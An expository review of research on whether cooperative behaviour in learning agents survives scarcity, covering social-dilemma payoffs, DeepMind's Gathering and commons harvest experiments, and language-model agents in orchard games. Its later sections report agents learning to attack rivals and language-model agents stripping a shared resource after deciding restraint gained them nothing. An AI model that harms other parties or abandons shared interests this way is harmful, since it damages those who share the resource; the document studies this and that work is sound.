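# Do cooperative dispositions learned under abundance survive scarcity and competition?

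## The question and the terms it needs

Economists, psychologists, biologists and, more recently, AI researchers study cooperation between parties who could profit by taking from one another. Much of the cooperation they observe happens when resources are plentiful, as with wide pasture, a full pot of money in a laboratory experiment, or a simulated orchard where apples grow back within moments. Whether it lasts once supplies run short or rivals appear depends on why the parties were cooperating, which tends to be hard to tell under abundance.

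Suppose two agents are gathering apples in an orchard with plenty of fruit. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, whether a person, an animal or a program. Each could knock the other down and take its apples, but neither does. One refrains because it gives weight to how the other fares. The other refrains because a fight takes time and the next tree is full. An observer would see no attacks from either agent and record the same behaviour for both.

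An early form of the puzzle appears in *Of Justice*, by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume imagined a world so abundant that nobody would think of marking off property. He then imagined a world as needy as ours in which people cared as much about others as about themselves, and nobody would mark off property there either. The one difference he noted is that the benevolent people would use common goods cautiously, considering each person's needs. That kind of caution makes no difference until something runs low. Hume also held that in extreme want, such as after a shipwreck or in a starving city, the rules of justice lapse for everybody.

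Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, make a similar distinction for AI agents between concern for others as an end in itself and instrumental reasons for cooperating, such as expecting a favour back. Their example is an agent that cooperates with a copy of itself. If it cooperates out of concern for the group, it should continue even when the copy's reward is opposed to its own, whereas if it cooperates only because the copy shares its goals, it should stop once their interests diverge.

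### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by defecting, or fears being exploited, although all do better if all cooperate. The smallest version has two players and two actions. In the matrix below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
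| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player's payoffs are R = 3, the reward for mutual cooperation; P = 1, the punishment for mutual defection; S = 0, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector; and T = 4, the temptation to defect against a cooperator. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S (or both). The condition on 2R rules out games in which the players would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating. Researchers call T > R greed and P > S fear, though both terms refer only to differences between payoffs.

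The matrix above is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which contains both greed and fear. The Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0) contains only fear. Nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, but a player who doubts that the partner will cooperate still has a reason to defect.

One property of these games matters a good deal for scarcity. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, point out that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the dilemma as it was. A drought that halves all four payoffs, to 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 2, therefore gives no new reason to defect. Shortage changes the incentives when it changes some payoffs more than others, for instance by making a stolen apple worth more to the thief while an attack costs no more than before. (The payoffs here have to measure what the agents value. Half the food is worth much less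 than half as much to someone whom it leaves below subsistence.)

### Shared resources

Many of the dilemmas in this field concern a common-pool resource, which is hard to fence off and leaves less for others whenever one user takes some. Fisheries, pastures and groundwater are the usual examples. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, describe such a resource as a stock, such as the fish in a lake, and a flow, the new fish that the stock produces. Harvesting too much shrinks the stock and so reduces every later flow. The sustainable yield is the largest harvest that the resource can replace before the next harvest.

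The problem arises because each person bears only part of the loss they cause. Suppose ten people fish a lake, and one extra fish caught today reduces future catches by three, spread evenly over all ten. The person who catches it gains one fish and loses 0.3, while the other nine lose 2.7 between them, so the catch benefits the fisher but harms the group. One fisher's restraint can't save the lake, because the others would still overfish.

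### Policies and learning from reward

A player in a matrix game cooperates or defects in a single move, but in an orchard a single move, such as walking towards a tree, is neither. Only a stretch of behaviour can show whether an agent is cooperating. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperativeness as a property of policies. A policy is the rule, learned or given, by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. To check whether a long game is a social dilemma, they let a cooperative and a defecting policy play each other in every pairing, take R, P, S and T from the long-run totals, and test the same inequalities.

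In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a number, the reward. In the variant used by Leibo et al. and Perolat et al., the agent estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. After every step, it corrects its estimate for the action it took, using the reward it received plus the highest estimate for any action in the new situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to learn about alternatives.

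In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once, each from its own rewards. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment and gives no weight to their payoffs. If such an agent leaves its neighbour alone, it learned to do so from its own past rewards, but the resulting policy may continue to spare the neighbour after those rewards change. Researchers can check whether it does by testing a frozen policy, one that no longer learns, in conditions that differ from those of its training. They call this difference a distribution shift.

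### Scarcity and competition

Scarcity means that there is less of a resource per user than each user needs or could take. It can occur when more users arrive, even if the resource itself does not change. Competition means that one party's success reduces another's, whether or not supply is short.

Scarcity and competition can each occur without the other. A single agent in a small orchard faces scarcity without competition. If it strips the trees, it alone goes hungry later, so it has every reason to learn restraint. Two chess players compete without scarcity, because one can win only if the other does not, however much food they have.

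A social dilemma can exist without a shortage. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use a game called Externality Mushrooms, in which eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, and a blue one gives 3, divided among all the other agents. Each agent is better off eating red, but the group is better off if everyone eats blue, even though supply is not the constraint.

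Scarcity and competition usually arrive together in a common pool. My catch barely affects yours when the lake is full of fish, but once it is nearly empty, every fish I catch is one you can't. A study that cuts the supply of a shared resource therefore tends to raise competition too, and a fall in cooperation could be a response to either.

### Three readings of "cooperative disposition"

A disposition is a tendency to behave a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never occur. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Here, a cooperative disposition means a tendency to help others or avoid harming them that persists, at least in part, when doing so begins to require sacrifice. The term could refer to at least three different things.

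It may be a fixed habit: the agent cooperates because that is what it does, without regard to the payoffs of the moment. It may be a conditional rule, such as "share if there is enough" or "cooperate if the others do". Tit-for-tat, which repeats whatever the partner did in the previous round, is the best-known rule of the latter kind. Or it may be a preference, in which the agent counts the other's payoff along with its own:

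value = own payoff + w × other's payoff

Here w is the weight on others. An agent with w = 0 is purely self-interested, and one with w = 1 values a neighbour's apple as much as its own.

Under the formula, if defecting would gain the agent an amount g and make the other lose an amount h, the agent cooperates when w × h is greater than g. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting gains the agent 1 and makes the other lose 3, whatever the other does, so cooperation requires w above 1/3. Willis and colleagues find the same boundary using a contract in which each of two players hands over a share of their payoffs. If the share is a quarter, the players are indifferent between the two actions, and if it is larger, cooperating is better. The fisher on the lake would gain 0.7 by defecting while the others would lose 2.7, so the boundary for w is about 0.26.

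If a shortage doubles the gain from defecting, so that R = 3, P = 2, S = 0 and T = 5, the boundary moves to 2/3. An agent with w = 0.5 cooperates in the first game and defects in the second. In a rich orchard, an attack wastes time and g is below zero, so an agent with w = 0 keeps the peace as reliably as one with w = 1. Peace under abundance is therefore no evidence that w is above zero. A pure contest is equally uninformative, because the winner's gain equals the loser's loss and any agent with w below 1 plays to win. The informative cases lie in between, where an agent loses something by sparing the other, but the other gains more than the agent loses.

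Programmers can write such a weight directly into a learning agent's reward. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) sets out the formulas in current use. The simplest multiplies the average outcome of the others by a constant, equivalent to w, and adds the result to the agent's own reward. Another common formula, inequity aversion, reduces the agent's reward when it is behind the others and, by a separate weight, when it is ahead of them. Being behind gives the agent a reason to punish those who take more, so it could turn hostile in a shortage without any change in its concern for fairness.

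The readings come apart in what they predict.

| Reading | Supply falls | Supply recovers | Learning continues throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | Cooperation goes on, even at a loss | Cooperation goes on | Cooperation fades if defecting earns more, and may not return |
| Rule: share if there is enough | Sharing stops below some level | Sharing resumes | The level itself can move |
| Rule: cooperate if others do | Cooperation lasts until someone defects, then unravels | Defection continues until someone makes a fresh start | The outcome depends on what the partners learn |
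| Preference with weight w | Cooperation stops where the cost exceeds w × the other's benefit | Cooperation resumes | Choices follow payoffs more closely; w lasts if the reward includes it |

Two tit-for-tat players who have both defected will keep copying each other's defection however full the orchard becomes, so a failure to recover doesn't prove that either player's concern for others has shrunk. The effect of further learning on w depends on whether w is in the reward or the policy. If the designer put w in the reward, further learning trains the agent to act on it. If w developed in the policy as a by-product of earlier training, and the current reward counts only the agent's own payoff, further learning can erode it, just as it can erode a habit.

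Some of the readings are also hard to tell apart when only supply varies. An agent that shares when there is enough and an agent with a modest w both stop sharing in a shortage and resume afterwards. They behave differently when the harm to the other changes while supply and the agent's own gain stay fixed, because only the agent with a modest w responds to that harm.

### Changed behaviour and changed preferences

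The agent with w = 0.5 stopped cooperating when the payoffs changed, although its preference stayed the same. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) applied this kind of explanation to behaviour in general. They proposed explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices or incomes, while treating tastes as stable. They offered this as a working assumption to be judged by its results, and granted that it cannot be proved directly.

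A change in beliefs can alter behaviour just as a change in payoffs can. In the Stag Hunt, a player with w = 0 does better by cooperating as long as it puts the chance that its partner will cooperate above one half. If a rumour of shortage pushes that estimate below one half, the player will defect, even though its payoffs and preference haven't changed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons to think that people's preferences change, including the success of explanations based on habit and imitation, and the way appetites vary with the state of the body, as feeding does with blood sugar. Hunger might well lower a person's w. But cooperation would fall whether or not w did, so a fall in cooperation can't show whether w changed.

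Philosophers use the terms "mask" and "mimic" for the ways behaviour can fail to match disposition. In the standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), packing material masks the fragility of a glass, so the glass would survive a blow, although many philosophers would still call it fragile. A mimic produces the behaviour where the disposition is missing. Abundance can mimic a cooperative disposition in an agent that has none, and fear of exploitation can mask a real one. Preferences can also shift without changing behaviour. If an agent's w fell from 0.9 to 0.5, it would still cooperate in the first matrix, and the change would show only when the gain from defecting rose.

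## The Gathering game: agents that turn aggressive when apples are scarce

A 2017 experiment by Leibo and colleagues at Google's AI lab DeepMind resembles the orchard in the opening example. They put two learning agents into a computer game called Gathering and varied how quickly its apples grew back. Each agent was rewarded only for the apples it collected itself. The agents still mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but they learned to attack when apples were scarce.

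### How the game works

Gathering takes place on a grid seen from above. An agent can see 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. At each step it moves one square, turns, stands still or fires a beam straight ahead. Collecting an apple earns a reward of 1, and the apple reappears after a set delay. Two hits from the beam "tag" an agent, which then disappears from the game for a set time. Firing uses up a step but carries no other penalty, and hitting a rival earns no reward. An attacker can benefit only by having the apples to itself while the rival is gone.

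The researchers varied the apple delay, which controls how scarce apples are, and the removal time, which controls how long a tagged agent stays out. They called the removal time "conflict-cost", which is a little confusing because a longer removal hurts the victim and makes an attack more rewarding for the attacker.

Apples in Gathering grow back after the delay no matter how many the agents pick, but in the harvest game of Perolat and colleagues, apples stop growing once the agents have picked them all. Agents in Gathering can't permanently use up the apples, so the experiment is about aggression rather than overuse.

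Both agents learned by the trial-and-error method described earlier, each using its own small neural network (two layers of 32 units) to make the estimates. This combination is called a deep Q-network. Each game lasted 1,000 steps, and training lasted 40 million steps. The agents acted entirely at random at first and still chose a random action a tenth of the time by the end. Because there were eight actions, random choices alone would produce a shot on one step in eight at first and one in eighty by the end. The researchers measured aggression as the number of shots divided by the time during which both agents were in play.

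### When the agents learned to attack

Agents fired most in orchards where apples were slow to return and a tagged rival stayed away for long. Leibo and colleagues are inconsistent about whether aggression requires both conditions. In a figure caption, they attribute aggressive policies to environments that combine scarce apples with long removals. In the main text, they write that policies were highly aggressive with scarce apples *or* long removals, and less aggressive with plentiful apples *or* short removals. The second version can't be right, because an orchard with scarce apples and short removals would be both highly aggressive and less aggressive. The caption also fits the incentives better, since an agent gains little by tagging a rival who will be back at once, or by removing rivals from an orchard that holds more apples than one agent can pick.

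The differences between orchards appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where further learning changed the rate of fire, it almost always raised it.

The researchers also varied the agents, starting with how much they valued future rewards. A learning agent discounts later rewards by a fixed factor per step. With the default factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away is worth about 0.78 of an apple now, and with a factor of 0.9, about 0.07. Patient agents attacked more. In theories of repeated games, patience usually helps cooperation because a patient player has more to lose from retaliation. In Gathering, it made attacks more attractive because the benefit of tagging a rival comes only later. Where apples were most abundant, even the patient agents stayed peaceful, because apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them.

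More memory had the opposite effect. The agents learned from a store of recent experience, which held 100,000 steps by default, and those with a store of a million steps attacked less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience helps an agent more with dodging the beam than with aiming it.

In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) report that agents with larger networks were more aggressive at every level of scarcity. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning to aim at a moving rival, whereas an agent can collect apples peacefully while barely noticing the other. Agents with small networks may therefore have been peaceful partly because they lacked the skill to attack. This is a third possible reason for leaving a neighbour alone, besides concern for the neighbour and having nothing to gain from a fight.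 Unlike having nothing to gain, it can also keep agents peaceful when apples are scarce.

### The Wolfpack game

In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a third player. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are close by. The premise is that a lone wolf risks losing the carcass to scavengers. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture or the distance was larger. They either met first and then looked for the prey, or one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before striking.

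In Wolfpack, larger networks made the agents more cooperative. Leibo and colleagues explain both this and the opposite result in Gathering by arguing that extra capacity helped the agents learn whichever behaviour was harder. In Wolfpack that was cooperation, because a joint hunt takes coordination, whereas a wolf can hunt alone without paying attention to its partner. The wolves had no more concern for each other than the apple gatherers did, since hunting together raised each wolf's own reward.

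Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied a different kind of agent and also found that the effect of greater sophistication depends on the situation. Populations of AI agents repeatedly decided whether to try to use a shared resource of limited capacity. Whether more sophisticated agents helped or harmed the group depended on the ratio of capacity to population.

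### Why plenty hides motives

A simplified model, made up for illustration and not taken from the experiment, shows the incentives in such an orchard. Suppose the orchard supplies s apples per step, each of two agents can pick at most one apple per step, and, for now, attacking takes no time. If the agents share, each gets s/2 apples per step, up to a maximum of 1. If one agent removes the other, it gets s, up to the same maximum, and its rival gets nothing.

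| Supply s | Each gets by sharing | Attacker gets | Attacker's gain | Rival's loss | w needed to spare the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1/3 |
| 4/3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The last column is the attacker's gain divided by the rival's loss, which is the boundary for w derived earlier. This ratio equals 2/s − 1 when s is between 1 and 2. An agent with w = 0.5 therefore spares its rival until supply falls below 4/3, then attacks even though its preference hasn't changed.

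A selfish agent, whose w is zero, behaves differently from that agent only when supply is between 4/3 and 2, where the selfish agent attacks and the other does not. At s = 2 neither can gain by attacking, and at s = 1.2 both attack. A researcher who tested them only at those two supply levels would see both agents stay peaceful at the first and attack at the second, and might conclude that neither cared about its rival.

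The real agents in Gathering had to spend time aiming. Suppose it takes k steps to tag a rival, during which the attacker picks nothing, and the rival then stays away for N steps. An agent with w = 0 gains by attacking if N times the gain per step exceeds k times its share. The removal therefore has to last more than 19 times as long as the aiming at s = 1.9, more than 3 times as long at s = 1.5, and only longer than the aiming at s = 1 or below. This would explain why scarcity and long removals together produced the most aggression, since an attack becomes worthwhile at shorter removals when apples are scarcer.

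The gain from an attack is largest at s = 1 and shrinks again below that because there are fewer apples to seize. In the model, this doesn't affect whether an agent attacks if it loses only time by fighting, because its time is also worth less in a poor orchard. It does matter if fighting uses energy. If keeping the rival away used energy worth 0.3 apples per step, a selfish agent would attack only when s was between 0.6 and 1.4.

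Biologists expect a similar pattern in animals. According to *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds*, an animal may be unable to defend sparse food because it would have to guard too large an area, while guarding abundant food wastes energy, so defence should usually peak at intermediate levels of food. *How Food Controls Aggression in Drosophila* found such a peak in pairs of male fruit flies. Fighting increased with the size of the food patch up to 707 square millimetres, then declined gradually up to 2,376, the largest size tested. Less food therefore doesn't always make animals more aggressive, and a group may be peaceful in severe scarcity only because the food isn't worth defending.

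### Finding w by changing the orchard

It is hard to infer motives from behaviour in a single setting, and research on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out an agent's rewards from what it does, treats this difficulty formally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the known result that many reward functions fit any behaviour in one fixed environment. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each never changes what the agent does. The rest arises because two agents who want different things can have the same best course of action in that environment. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments freely can remove this second kind of ambiguity with only a small number of experiments.

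In the simplified orchard, if an agent spares its rival at s = 1.5, its w is at least 1/3. If it also attacks at s = 1.2, its w is at most 2/3. Its choice at s = 4/3 then shows which side of 1/2 its w is on, and each further test can halve the range again. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a related result for agents that favour better actions without always choosing the best one. An observer can recover such an agent's rewards, up to a constant, from its behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or in one environment with two different discount factors.

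These proofs assume that the agent has the same rewards in every environment. Amin and Singh also assume that it behaves optimally in each. An agent that never learned to aim violates that second assumption, and an observer who didn't know it had never learned would mistake its poor aim for a high w.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, trained Gathering agents by adding a fraction w of the rival's reward to each agent's own. They used 0 for a defecting policy and 0.5 for a cooperative one, and kept the apple delay at 40 steps and the removal time at 20. They then blended the two policies in different proportions and played the blends against each other. The pair earned more in total when both agents were more cooperative, but each agent could earn more for itself by cooperating less, so these settings fall within the range where w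 makes a difference. Leibo and colleagues had varied the apple supply with w fixed at zero, while Wang and colleagues varied w with the supply fixed, so neither study shows how much scarcity an agent trained with a weight of 0.5 would tolerate before it attacked. Willis and colleagues, who estimated how much self-interest agents can retain before cooperation breaks down in other games of this type, list the effect of scarcity on that limit as a question for future work.

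Peace when apples are scarce can also be misleading. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models wrote programs to control ten agents in a larger version of Gathering. The map had about 120 places for apples, and each apple took 25 steps to return, so it could supply roughly 4.8 apples per step, or less than half an apple per agent. When the language models received figures on equality and peace along with the average reward, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never fired. Given only the average reward, they still divided the map but added combat routines, which wasted actions.

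In both versions all ten agents ran the same program, and the language model was instructed to maximise the average reward per agent. Moving an apple from one copy to another doesn't change that average, so the instructions amounted to w = 1 for every copy, and attacks could only waste time. The peaceful programs show that language models can find an efficient way to share scarce apples when the score counts every agent's apples equally. We can't infer from them what the models would write for agents with opposed interests.

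### Learning in scarcity and moving into scarcity

In the Gathering experiments, the researchers trained separate agents for each combination of apple delay and removal time, and kept those settings the same throughout training. The agents that attacked when apples were scarce had therefore never trained with plentiful apples. The result attracted a lot of press coverage, much of it alarmed. The popular-science site ScienceAlert wrongly suggested that the researchers had reduced a peaceful pair's supply, reporting that things went smoothly while there were enough apples but that the two agents turned aggressive as soon as the apples "began to dwindle".

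The main result therefore shows what selfish agents learn when apples are scarce throughout training. To find out how peaceful agents behave when apples become scarce, researchers would have to train agents where apples are plentiful and then move them to an environment with few. Comparing separate groups of agents, each trained in only one of these environments, can't answer that question.

If agents trained in abundance were moved to scarcity with their policies frozen, they might keep picking apples as before, since they would have had little practice in aiming. They might instead start shooting, if they had learned to fire on the rare occasions when few apples were in view. If they kept learning, they would probably become aggressive in time, because their reward would favour attacks just as it did for agents that started out in scarcity. The time this took would measure how persistent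 their peaceful behaviour was.

Training new agents at every supply level can still reveal a weight on others' outcomes that a designer wrote into the reward, but not one that an agent acquired as a by-product of past experience, because the agents at each level start with none.

Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, objected more broadly that we learn nothing from the experiment, because machines learn what we teach them, and anyone who doesn't want agents to shoot shouldn't give them guns. He has a point about the rewards. An agent that is rewarded only for its own apples, has a beam and gains from using it will tend to learn to use it. But nobody rewarded the agents for shooting itself, and the effect of network size was not obvious from the payoffs. That effect also ran in opposite directions in Gathering and Wolfpack, although both games can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's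 Dilemma.

### What the payoff matrices measured

One part of the study did test agents in orchards other than the ones they were trained in. To find out which settings of Gathering were social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues paired cooperative and defecting policies as described earlier. They took the cooperative policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and the defecting policies from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. For every combination of apple delay and removal time, they repeatedly drew policies from the two groups and played them against each other until the average rewards settled. This gave an empirical payoff matrix, which estimates R, T, S and P from play instead of deriving them from the rules.

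Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both greed and fear encourage defection. Greed encouraged it because an agent that removed its rival could take all the apples. Fear encouraged it because an agent that never fired could spend much of the game out of play, whereas two aggressive agents tended to take turns tagging each other, which gave each some time alone with the apples.

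The simplified orchard gives a similar result, assuming that two attackers each have the orchard to themselves half the time and that a peaceful agent gets nothing when it meets an attacker.

| Supply s | R | T | P | S | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Fear without greed |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | No dilemma, since sharing pays no more than fighting |

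When apples are plentiful (s = 2), a selfish agent (w = 0) does best to stay peaceful if it expects its rival to do the same, but it does better to shoot if it expects an attack. Abundance therefore removes greed as a motive for aggression but leaves fear, so peace between selfish agents still depends on what each expects of the other.

In Wolfpack, the same procedure produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken. Chicken has greed but no fear (for example, R = 3, T = 4, S = 1 and P = 0), so a player does better to cooperate if the other player is certain to defect.

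To build the payoff matrices for Gathering, Leibo and colleagues placed policies learned in abundance into games where apples were scarce, which is close to the test that the main experiment lacks. But they reported only the rewards from these matches, not how often the agents trained in abundance fired. The only evidence on this is indirect. To explain why a peaceful agent does so badly against an aggressive one, they write that it doesn't try to tag its rival. If that describes the agents trained in abundance accurately, they stayed peaceful in scarcity even while under attack. This would fit cooperation being a fixed habit, or the agents simply being unable to aim. Concern for the rival is less likely, because nothing in their training rewarded them for another agent's apples. A count of their shots would have filled in part of a train-and-test grid, which compares agents from each training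 condition in every test condition.

Empirical payoff matrices also usually cover only a few of the possible strategies, and their payoffs are estimates from noisy or sparse data (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*). The Gathering matrices include only one peaceful and one aggressive type of policy. They leave out, for example, agents that fire only after being hit, and such agents could make peace much easier to sustain when apples are scarce.

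A two-by-two matrix also can't represent more than two players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, instead used Schelling diagrams, which show how an agent's payoff from cooperating or defecting varies with the number of others who cooperate. To get cooperators for a harvesting game, they changed the environment so that some agents couldn't pick apples where few were left. Those agents would have spared the last apples whatever they had learned, so the diagrams can establish that the game is a social dilemma, but not whether any agent was disposed to hold back.

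## The commons harvest game: conflict that starts in scarcity and spreads

In Gathering, the researchers decided how scarce the apples were. In the harvest game that Perolat and colleagues built at DeepMind in the same year, the agents could make apples scarce by picking them faster than they grew back. Twelve learning agents played this game repeatedly under fixed rules. For about the first 900 games, they mostly left each other alone. By then they had become so good at picking apples that they began to strip the orchard in every game. About 600 games later, the orchard started to recover because the agents had learned to knock one another out of play.

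### How the orchard grows back

The agents move around a grid and learn by the same method as in Gathering, with each agent learning only from the apples it collects. Whether a picked apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
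| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets a reward of 1, but no more apples grow there for anyone during that game. The orchard resets when the game ends at about 1,000 steps.

As in Gathering, agents can fire a beam that brings no direct reward or penalty. Here a single hit removes an agent for 25 steps. In earlier laboratory versions of the game, people could pay to fine one another. A fine lowers someone's score but lets them keep harvesting, whereas removing an agent also gives the apples time to regrow.

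Perolat and colleagues first put a single agent in a small orchard, where even a player moving at random sometimes picks every apple. The agent learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible policy. An agent trained with this method can therefore learn restraint when the benefit of holding back goes to that same agent.

### Four measures of group behaviour

The researchers defined four measures of how a group of N agents behaves over a game of T steps. In the formulas, Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i.

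- **Efficiency** is the number of apples the whole group collects per step: U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T.
- **Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ). It equals 1 if all agents collect the same amount, and 1/12 if one agent out of twelve collects everything.
- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their apples: S = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i picks an apple. Steady picking through a game of 1,000 steps gives about 500. Steady picking that strips the orchard by step 500 gives about 250.
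- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play: P = (N × T − steps lost to removals) / T. With twelve agents it is 12 if nobody scores a hit, and each hit lowers it by 25/1,000, or 0.025.

None of these measures captures motives. Agents that are bad at harvesting can score as high on sustainability as agents that hold back, and shots that miss don't change the peace score.

### Peace, collapse and recovery

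Perolat and colleagues call the first phase of training "naïvety". At first the agents wandered at random and picked whatever apples they came across, which left plenty on the trees. Tagging a rival brought no benefit, so they soon learned not to do it. They also learned to head for the densest patches of apples.

The second phase, "tragedy", began around game 900. Each agent had become more skilled, and together they picked so fast that the trees had no time to recover. At the worst point, they had stripped the orchard about halfway through each game. They were collecting less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

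The third phase, "maturity", began around game 1,500. Efficiency and sustainability rose again while peace fell. The agents had discovered that when hardly any apples were left, tagging a rival saved those apples for themselves. They then learned to tag at higher and higher levels of abundance. With fewer agents harvesting at any one time, the orchard lasted through the whole game. After thousands of games, efficiency was only slightly higher than at the start, when the agents were wandering about.

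The agents created the scarcity that ended the peace by becoming more skilled. Part of that skill came from the training schedule, which cut the share of random moves from 100% to 10%. This game is more relevant than Gathering to whether peaceful habits last, because the same agents met plenty first and shortage later. Their peacefulness did not last, but they were still learning, and other agents' apples did not count toward their rewards. The 600 or so games between the start of the collapse and the recovery are also a poor measure of how firmly the habit held, because the agents may have needed much of that time to learn to aim.

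A reviewer of the paper by Perolat and colleagues asked how many runs were averaged to produce the training curves, and the published caption doesn't give the number. The episode numbers are best read as describing the published runs rather than fixed properties of the game.

### Why tagging spread to richer conditions

Agents that had learned to tag in a nearly bare orchard may have gone on to tag in fuller ones for at least two reasons. One is that removing some rivals early protects later harvests. In the simplified orchard of the previous section, apples kept coming however many the agents picked, so a rival did no harm when supply was high. In the harvest game, eleven skilled rivals will soon strip even a full orchard. Because an agent's estimate of the value of each situation draws on its estimate for the next one, the benefit of having fewer rivals would tend to appear first in its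 estimates for the bare orchard and then in those for the moments leading up to it.

The other possible reason is habit. A neural network trained to fire when it sees three apples may also fire when it sees ten, even if the shot gains nothing. Researchers could separate the two explanations by freezing the mature policies and moving the agents to an orchard they can't deplete. The agents would stop shooting there if they were responding to payoffs, and continue despite the abundance if shooting was a habit learned in scarcity.

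### Removing the beam, or giving it to one agent

When Perolat and colleagues disabled tagging, the agents often stripped the orchard before the game ended, and final sustainability was much lower than in runs with tagging. This is strong evidence that the recovery depended on removing rivals. Later descriptions of the mature phase disagree on this. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, describe agents adopting harvesting strategies that balance immediate reward against preservation. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the sustainability to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint, which better fits the runs without tagging.

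In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It drove the others out of a small territory and harvested sustainably there. It collected more apples than the others, which mostly stripped the rest of the orchard. The armed agent had the same kind of reward as the others and no more concern for anyone than they had. It held back because the apples it left on the trees would probably be its own later, as they were for the agent that had an orchard to itself.

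Inequality rose when the researchers divided the orchard into walled regions, again giving all twelve agents the beam. It was greatest when each region had a single entrance, which made the region easy to defend, and lower with more entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. Its lead eventually faded when the regions were equally rich, but when one region had denser apples, the others never caught up.

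### Groups that did not recover

The recovery also depends on how the agents learn. Caftory and colleagues reproduced the collapse and recovery with deep Q-networks, the method Perolat and colleagues had used. When they trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer method that improves a policy in small steps using recent experience, the agents stripped the orchard and never recovered, no matter how long they trained. Caftory and colleagues suggest that once every agent is greedy, recent experience contains nothing better to learn from, whereas a deep Q-network also learns from a store of older games.

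PPO agents did recover with a different reward. A separate network learned to predict which of two whole games had gone better for the group, and the agents learned from its predictions instead of from their own apples. In one version, the network came to give a lower reward for picking an apple with no others around it. This produced restraint without relying on exclusion, but only because the designers had built the group's results into each agent's reward.

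Language models have also struggled with the game. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed teams of five in orchards where apples differed in value and speed of regrowth. The models had to discover how both varied with colour and ripeness. Each team played five rounds in the same orchard, and its members could keep notes between rounds but not talk to each other. The instructions warned that a stripped patch would never regrow, and told each agent that only its own points counted.

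Eight models each played in a team of copies of themselves, and every team exhausted the orchard in every round. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made it last longest. After the first round, one of its agents wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." The orchard lasted longer in the second round, but from the third round on, nearly all the Claude agents concluded that holding back gained them nothing because the others would take the apples anyway. In a mixed team with four other models, Claude stopped holding back, and the orchard ran out as fast as it did for the greedier teams. Agents could also zap a rival out of play for 12 steps, but one Claude agent noted that zapping the worst offender once or twice had not stopped it.

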